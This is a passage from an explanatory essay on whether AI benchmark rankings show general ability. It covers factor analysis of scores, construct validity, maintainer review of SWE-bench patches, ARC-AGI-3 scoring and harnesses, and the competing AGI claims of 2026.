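| Cheating | The rules, and each model's score before and after their use |
| Substitution | The share of attempts that another model finished |

Readers could answer most of these questions from complete records of every attempt, but publishing the records for private tasks would reveal the tasks. An independent auditor could instead read those records and publish the error rates.

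## Does a high rank on many tests show a general ability?

A model that leads in coding, physics and office work may be using one general ability for all three, or its developer may have trained it separately for each. Psychologists have argued over a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained the pattern.

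AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. In data from Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If most of this correlation comes from one underlying ability, a model that ranks high on many tests has more of that ability and should also do well on tests that nobody has run.

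### Factor analysis with three tests

*Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations between tests. With one factor, the equation for test $j$ is

$$z_j = \lambda_j g + e_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a model's score on test $j$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The model's position on the factor is $g$, and $e_j$ is everything that affects only this test, including luck. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the factor. If the $e_j$ terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

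Suppose that coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.72, coding and factual recall at 0.63, and mathematics and factual recall at 0.56. The squared loading of coding is then

$$\lambda_{\text{coding}}^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

so its loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for recall. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of scores between models) that comes from the factor. That is 81% for coding, 64% for mathematics and 49% for recall, or 65% on average.

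At least four tests are needed to check whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can usually reproduce three positive correlations exactly. If a fourth test, on medicine, has a loading of 0.6 and factual recall has a loading of 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.42. If the actual correlation is 0.75, they share something that coding and mathematics lack, and the analysis needs a second factor.

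The percentage of variance explained also depends on the method. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including some of the noise in each test. On the same three correlations, it gives 76% instead of 65%. Some researchers report a share of the *common variance*, which leaves out everything specific to one test. By that measure, a single factor always explains 100%.

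### One large factor

Early studies of language models disagreed on the number of factors. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 2024, using 591 models and 12 tests. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced "observational scaling laws", reducing each model's benchmark scores to a few components and using those to predict its results on other tasks.

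More recent data still show one dominant factor. Zhu uses scores that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026 for models at particular effort settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses an earlier set from the same company. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects them for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The table includes only models with scores on every test in the analysis.

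| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For people, the figure is typically between 40% and 60%, according to Krakauer. The two highest figures in the table come from only four or five tests, too few to be likely to include an unusual one. In the broader collection used in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which included tests of video, vision and computer use, the first component explained only about half the variance, though Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

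Predicting scores is a more demanding check than calculating a percentage of variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's public scores, with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. They chose the five using the same data, which probably understates the error. In a stricter test, they learned the pattern only from older models and predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from five known scores each. The median error was 4.8 points.

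This is strong evidence that a model's results on familiar kinds of tests predict its results on other familiar kinds. But an error of nearly 5 points is too large for ranking the leading models. On FrontierCode 2.0, for example, only 4 points separated first place from third.

Correlations between tests also shrink when only the best models are compared. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models because 80% of the variance on each comes from a shared ability. Among the leaders, the standard deviation of that ability might be only a third as large, while the noise stays the same. The correlation would then fall to about 0.3, close to the 0.26 between StarSkirmish and the Intelligence Index. A general factor can therefore explain why this year's models beat those from 2023 on almost everything without determining which of this year's models is best.

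### What one number leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis had positive weights for tests in which agents use computers and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding.

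Other researchers found different second components. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' data, it separated competition mathematics and agentic search from coding and long documents. In Krakauer's, it separated harder mathematics and science from simple arithmetic and code. The first component appears in every collection, but the second seems to depend on which tests and models the researcher included.

Zhu tested whether this leftover structure is useful by taking each of the four tests meant to represent professional or agentic work and predicting its scores from the other 11 tests. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically significant with the methods that predicted best, but with another type of method the average predicted better. Only one factor was large enough to keep by the usual comparison with random data,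 though with 96 rows that comparison could easily miss small factors.

So a single index loses a little information useful for prediction. A buyer choosing between two models with similar totals should still look at their scores on the individual tests.

### One ability, or training on everything?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own training, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to train them all.

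A general factor could come from how developers spend their budgets, even if the skills tested were unrelated. Suppose training a model on either code or law did not improve it at the other. If three developers had budgets of 1, 2 and 3 units, and each spent half on code and half on law, their models would rank in the same order on both tests.

Time has a similar effect. Newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and better training methods, so a collection of models from 2019 to 2025 will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point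 fall. In Krakauer's smaller sample, the same kind of correction lowered the first component's share of all variance from 90% to 77%.

Models released at about the same time still tend to be good or bad at many things together, so progress over time is not the whole explanation. But this doesn't rule out the contingent world, because developers working in the same month have very different budgets.

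Model size may also be part of the explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied models of known size and argued that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, correcting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Frontier developers mostly keep their models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't repeat this correction on the leading models.

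Someone who believes in a general ability can accept all of this. If a larger network is better at everything, including tasks its developer never trained it for, then size produces the general ability. The two sides disagree about how models perform on those untrained tasks. Correlations between scores can't settle the disagreement, because outsiders rarely know which tasks a model was trained on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether the scores follow the general factor, but acknowledges that it is hard to know what would be unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

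Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and Zhu's much larger set from 2026 shows no sign of a collapse in the general factor.

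### The tests resemble one another

A large first factor may also mean that the tests are alike. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied principal component analysis to ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95% of the variance. That is a larger share than in any of the broader collections, but it doesn't make cybersecurity a better measure of general ability than a mixture of subjects, because tests that call for similar skills will produce a large shared factor even when those skills are narrow.

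Most benchmarks have text instructions, answers that a program or an expert can check, and feedback within minutes or hours. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market, using an AI model to match their tasks to occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3%. Wang and colleagues think developers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

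Programming is more useful outside its own field than these percentages suggest, because software can do part of the work in many other jobs. Still, a general factor from these tests can't measure how well a model handles a dispute between colleagues, or a plan whose success won't be clear for two years.

The usual tests leave out some abilities, such as learning from experience. Epoch AI tests this ability by having models play the same complex board game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from earlier games. A person with high general ability would probably improve.

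Haznitrama and colleagues gave AI models tests that psychologists designed for people, including puzzles with abstract patterns, a search for hidden tokens, and a card game whose rules change without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which supports the idea of a general ability. However, scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the benchmark average, although the true correlation could be as high as 0.7 because the study tested ten models or fewer.

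### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers look for evidence that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, that scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability and differ from those on tests of other abilities, and that scores predict performance outside the test. The general-factor argument mostly provides evidence of agreement between tests. Strong agreement between tests that are supposed to measure different things can count against them, because it suggests that they measure fewer distinct abilities than their names imply.

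*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how carefully researchers establish construct validity. The team searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
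| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Even when a paper gave a definition, it often defined a disputed concept, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from easily available data.

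Taking test questions from a convenient source can distort a benchmark's results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark built from AIME problems may overstate how well a model would do with awkward numbers. Benchmarks built from bugs in software projects have a similar problem. OpenAI points out that programmers usually wrote the tests for these bugs to confirm one particular repair, not to judge every possible solution.

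The review shows that published evidence is often missing, but this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are invalid. It covers academic papers up to 2024, so it doesn't assess the newer private tests in the Intelligence Index. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the ability precisely, measuring its parts separately, and choosing tasks that represent the whole range.

The evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks is mixed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict how well models do on tasks that depend on implied meaning, after allowing for the models' size, family and other scores. Some benchmarks predicted performance on some of these tasks, but not consistently. Improved versions of the benchmarks mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and predicted performance little better.

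### From test scores to accepted work

A more direct check is to ask whether people would use what a model produces. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three Python projects. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

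They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the rates averaged 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, and about half the models' changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

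The benchmark ranked the models in roughly the right order, since both scores and approvals rose between the oldest and newest models. It was less reliable for models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4 had 60 changes that passed the tests, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR found hardly any improvement in the share that maintainers would accept. GPT-5 had about as many passing changes as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

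Better automatic tests could catch some of these failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study in which stronger tests changed about 25% to 41% of the rankings on two versions of SWE-bench. METR also stresses that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. With better instructions, the same models might have passed many more reviews. The newest model in METR's study was from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

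Randomised trials instead measure how AI affects people's productivity. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two with opposite results. Among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI raised productivity by 26% on average, mostly for junior staff. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were 19% slower with AI. At the time, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems.

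Both trials compared work with AI to work without it, so they didn't test whether a higher-ranked model would have helped more. They do show that the benefit depends heavily on the person and the project, which a model's rank can't reflect. Both used models that are now old.

More recent data cover many more people but have no control group. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. Part of one person's benefit had become extra work for someone else. Most coding benchmarks score each task separately, so they would not measure that extra work.

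Similarly, in METR's November 2026 measurements, models did much better on long technical tasks than on designing new AI evaluations.

### What breadth and contests add

A model that ranks high on many different tests is unlikely to owe its rank to one narrow skill or one leaked test. Head-to-head contests provide evidence that additional standard benchmarks can't, because no answer key contains an opponent's next move. If the general factor is real, models that rank high on benchmarks should also tend to do well in these contests.

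Rankings of the leading models agree poorly so far. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon finished in that order on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. In Game Arena's November ranking, Argon was first of the four and Opus 5.5 was last, and the rank correlation between the two lists was −0.8. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much about one time in six. The models are also close enough in ability for small differences to reverse their order.

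Doing well in both kinds of ranking is therefore stronger evidence of general ability than leading only the index. By that standard, the evidence in autumn 2026 was stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Opus 5.5. Astra was one point behind on the index, but it won StarSkirmish outright and finished seven places higher in Game Arena.

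## What can rankings show about claims of AGI?

A ranking compares models with each other, so it can't by itself show whether any of them has reached AGI. Ten models could be ranked from first to last whether all of them had reached AGI or none had. A ranking is relevant to AGI only if it includes a human reference point, such as human competitors. Even then, someone has to decide how good a model must be, at which tasks, and compared with which people.

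### Four definitions and the evidence they need

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A Competent AGI has to match that median on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Testing this would require a broad sample of tasks and skilled people's results on each. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed lack those human results.

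*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from human test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. Showing that an AI meets this definition requires measuring every ability separately, including those that are hard to sell.

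OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Showing that a system meets this definition requires evidence that it can do jobs across the economy with little supervision, and a comparison with the people who do those jobs now. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. A good score would have helped support a claim of AGI, but GDPval tests separate assignments, not whole jobs.

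ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Evidence of AGI under this definition has to show how quickly a model learns something unfamiliar, not how well it already programs.

A model could meet some of these definitions but not others. One that matched skilled adults at most tasks but couldn't remember anything from one day to the next might be a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but it would fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

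### How an average hides a missing ability

The next table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 in 2025, alongside scores for two invented models, Spruce and Willow. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-5 | Spruce | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 10 | 9 |
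| Working memory | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Vision | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Hearing | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Speed | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | **57** | **90** | **90** |

Spruce and Willow have the same total score, but Spruce can't store anything new. In an office job, it would do very well on the first day but would have learned nothing after a year. An employer would notice this within a week, but a composite index might never show it. The tests in the Intelligence Index score each task separately, so a model that forgot everything between tasks would lose no points.

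The total could instead be a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Willow would still get 90%, but Spruce and GPT-5 would get zero because each has at least one score of zero. This rule is too harsh for some abilities, because a deaf adult can't do the hearing tasks but clearly has general intelligence. The profile of ten scores is therefore more informative than either total, and people can disagree about which gaps matter.

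A harness can also make up for poor memory by letting the model keep notes in files. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares types of AGI definition, notes a related ambiguity in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. It also concludes that the systems of 2025 fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile. Those scores are now old, so GPT-5's 57% can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

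### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, so it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels. According to the test's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help little. They keep 110 of the games private.

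The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful person finished a level in $h$ moves and the model needed $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels have more weight, and a model can't get full marks for a game unless it finishes every level.

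At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50% at max effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The models finished almost none of the levels. Slow play can't explain scores this low, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a model that finished every level would score at least 4%.

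ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares these results with a human score of 100% and describes the difference as a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and adapt. The human score means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game beat it on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, succeeded. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the success rate on the full set is probably lower.

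momom2, a commenter on an online forum, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", because the designers chose a measure that guarantees a high human score and heavily penalises anything below it. The criticism is partly right. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so a model needs to match the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player. But a softer scoring rule would have left most of the gap in March, since the models weren't finishing levels that many untrained people could.

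### From under 1% to 100%

The next table shows how quickly the scores rose. The third column is for ARC Prize's own harness, which lets a model pass notes to itself from move to move. The last column is for a harness adapted to the developer's system, which also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

| Model | Reported | ARC Prize's standard setup | Adapted setup |
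|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The July score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The December scores and both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort.

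The adapted setup originated in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after each move. When OpenAI turned on two settings in its public API, one to keep the reasoning and one to condense long histories, the score tripled. In OpenAI's harness, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

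ARC Prize based its original rule on tests of harnesses that people had built after studying a few of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without such a harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that these harnesses contained human solutions that didn't transfer to new games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that ARC Prize counts anything a company offers all its customers through its public interface as part of the model, but not any extra help from outside.

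By that rule, OpenAI's two settings can reasonably be counted as part of the model, because they contain no advice about puzzle games and any customer can use them. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore too strong. The adapter keeps what the model has already worked out, but it doesn't solve anything itself. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score is still unfair. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points.

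The score from the shared setup is better for ranking models, but the score from a setup that preserves a system's reasoning between moves is more relevant to claims about AGI. Those claims concern what a system can do under reasonable conditions, and few people would test a person's intelligence by erasing their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Astra's efficiency also depends on whether one counts moves or money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so by that measure it learns more efficiently than people. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $20 per game. Astra therefore cost nearly 20 times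 as much per game as people did in September, though prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly.

### What does a perfect score prove?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what frontier models can do, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Each game also takes a person minutes, so the test can't show whether a model has long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked in 2025.

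Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk in the spring that passing the test wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as no AI had passed, people could be very confident that it hadn't. This makes passing a necessary condition for AGI, but the reasoning holds only if every AGI would pass in the harness used. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model can fail partly because of what the harness discards.

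How much a pass should count depends on how likely a system short of AGI was to pass. Suppose that someone gives a model a probability $p$ of being AGI before the test, and is sure that any AGI would pass. If a system short of AGI would pass with probability $f$, then after a pass the probability should be

$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 10%, the result is 69% if $f$ is 5% and 12% if $f$ is 80%. So someone who thought only a truly general system could beat ARC-AGI-3 should have changed their mind a lot in September, while someone who expected developers to find a way to beat it without one should hardly have changed theirs.

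Donkers, speaking only for himself, had been in the first group. He thought solving the test would take a completely new approach to AI, and that a big laboratory wouldn't do it with money and computing power. Astra solved it less than six months after the launch. OpenAI credits the model to heavy investment in established kinds of training, and told reporters that the training run was its largest so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. Someone who shared Donkers's view could conclude either that Astra is closer to AGI than they had thought possible, or that the test demanded less than they had thought.

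*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides good evidence for the second view. It describes a system built for ARC Prize's annual contest around an open-source model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, though some of its entries used extra training. This score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the company leaderboard, because the two leaderboards use different games. But a small system with purpose-built software did well on a test of general intelligence, which makes a high score weaker evidence of generality.

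ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, gives an even clearer example. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in the 2026 contest. Again the tasks weren't identical, but o3 could write software and discuss medicine, and a model that small almost certainly can't. Ranking the two by these scores would put them in the wrong order for general ability.

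ARC Prize suspects that frontier models got some of their points on the first two versions by training on very large numbers of similar puzzles. While Google's Gemini 3 was solving one of them, its reasoning called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colors to display its grids, but neither ARC nor the color code was mentioned in the prompt. The model must have seen a lot of ARC data in training, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games very different from the public ones. It also asks developers whether they trained on ARC, according to Kamradt, but has to rely on their answers.

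The same history also supports the opposite view. The first ARC test came out in 2019, and models did not beat it until 2024. They beat the second in little more than a year and the third in less than six months. Chollet and his colleagues designed all three to resist memorisation, and each new one required something that the previous one had not. If models were only learning tricks for particular tests, a new format should have stopped them for longer. Such fast progress is hard to explain unless models have become broadly better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

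Before the launch, ARC Prize advertised ARC-AGI-3 as "the first eval that measures human-like intelligence in AI". It also wrote, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks do. If both descriptions were right, a system that beat the typical human player on nearly every level would be close to human-like intelligence. ARC Prize now rejects that conclusion, so it has to accept that the games measured less than it advertised.

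### Who claimed what in 2026

In April, ARC Prize released the data from its human testers and made one of the year's most direct claims about AGI: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The best support for the claim was that some untrained people beat every game, while models could hardly finish a level. The weakest step was treating the models' scores as a fair measure of what they could learn, even though the harness let them carry over so little information. Astra's later success doesn't refute the claim, which was about the models available in April.

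On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, quotes a weaker version, that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing.

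The best support for Brockman's view is the breadth of the results. OpenAI announced Astra with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99% on ARC-AGI-3, 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, and leading results in computer use and professional work. Few earlier models had combined expert knowledge with fast learning of unfamiliar games. The argument is weakest in moving from these scores to AGI, because Brockman didn't give a threshold. By OpenAI's own economic definition, the claim needs evidence about most economically valuable work, and the benchmarks cover only part of it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI" and reads Brockman's remark as a prediction about how AGI's arrival will be dated in hindsight, like the start of the smartphone era. On that reading, no test taken in 2026 could confirm the remark.

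Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining AGI, and Marcus for turning to a list of ten harder requirements from a bet after he had helped develop the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Forrester thinks several of these requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

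Marcus is right about Huang's post, because a claim of AGI can't be checked without a definition. Forrester's complaint is also fair. If a critic changes the definition whenever a model gets close to meeting it, no result can count as evidence of AGI. Testing Astra on the ten abilities in the 2025 definition and publishing every score, including the one for long-term memory, would be the obvious way to settle this argument.

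Astra's successor did even better on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article from Brazil, reports both its perfect score and users' complaints about faults. A model can learn new games faster than most people and still be unreliable in daily work.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence of what AI can do comes from outside the rankings. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI has produced a proof concerning the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks.

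These solutions to open mathematical problems avoid several weaknesses of benchmarks. Models could not have memorised the answers, because none were known. Mathematicians and proof-checking software can examine every step, so a faulty answer key cannot give credit for a wrong solution. There is also no maximum score to reach, and the comparison with people is clear because many excellent mathematicians had tried the problems and failed.

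However, a single proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, as a benchmark score does. Readers hear much less about the problems models tried and failed to solve than about those they solved. Someone also chose the problem, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the Riemann proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. Most importantly, a famous proof shows a system's best performance, whereas most definitions of AGI depend on how it performs across a wide range of tasks. A model that can prove a great theorem could still lose money running a small shop, as leading models did in Andon Labs' trial with real businesses.

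In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous conjecture but scored very low on puzzle games that many ordinary people can finish. OpenAI took the mathematics as a sign that something was wrong with the game results, and its test with the two settings showed that it was at least partly right. A sceptic could have concluded instead that skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at unfamiliar games. Either result alone would have been misleading, because the game score made the model look worse at new problems than it was, and the proof didn't indicate that the model would get stuck on the second level.

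Faisal writes that the ARC Prize team thinks the proofs rely on the same abilities as success on ARC-AGI-3, which are setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The team also thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The first three versions had a clear human standard, because ordinary people could solve the tasks without training. If most people can't solve the new tasks, a model's failure on ARC-AGI-4 will be weaker evidence against AGI, because the model may lack something that most people lack too.
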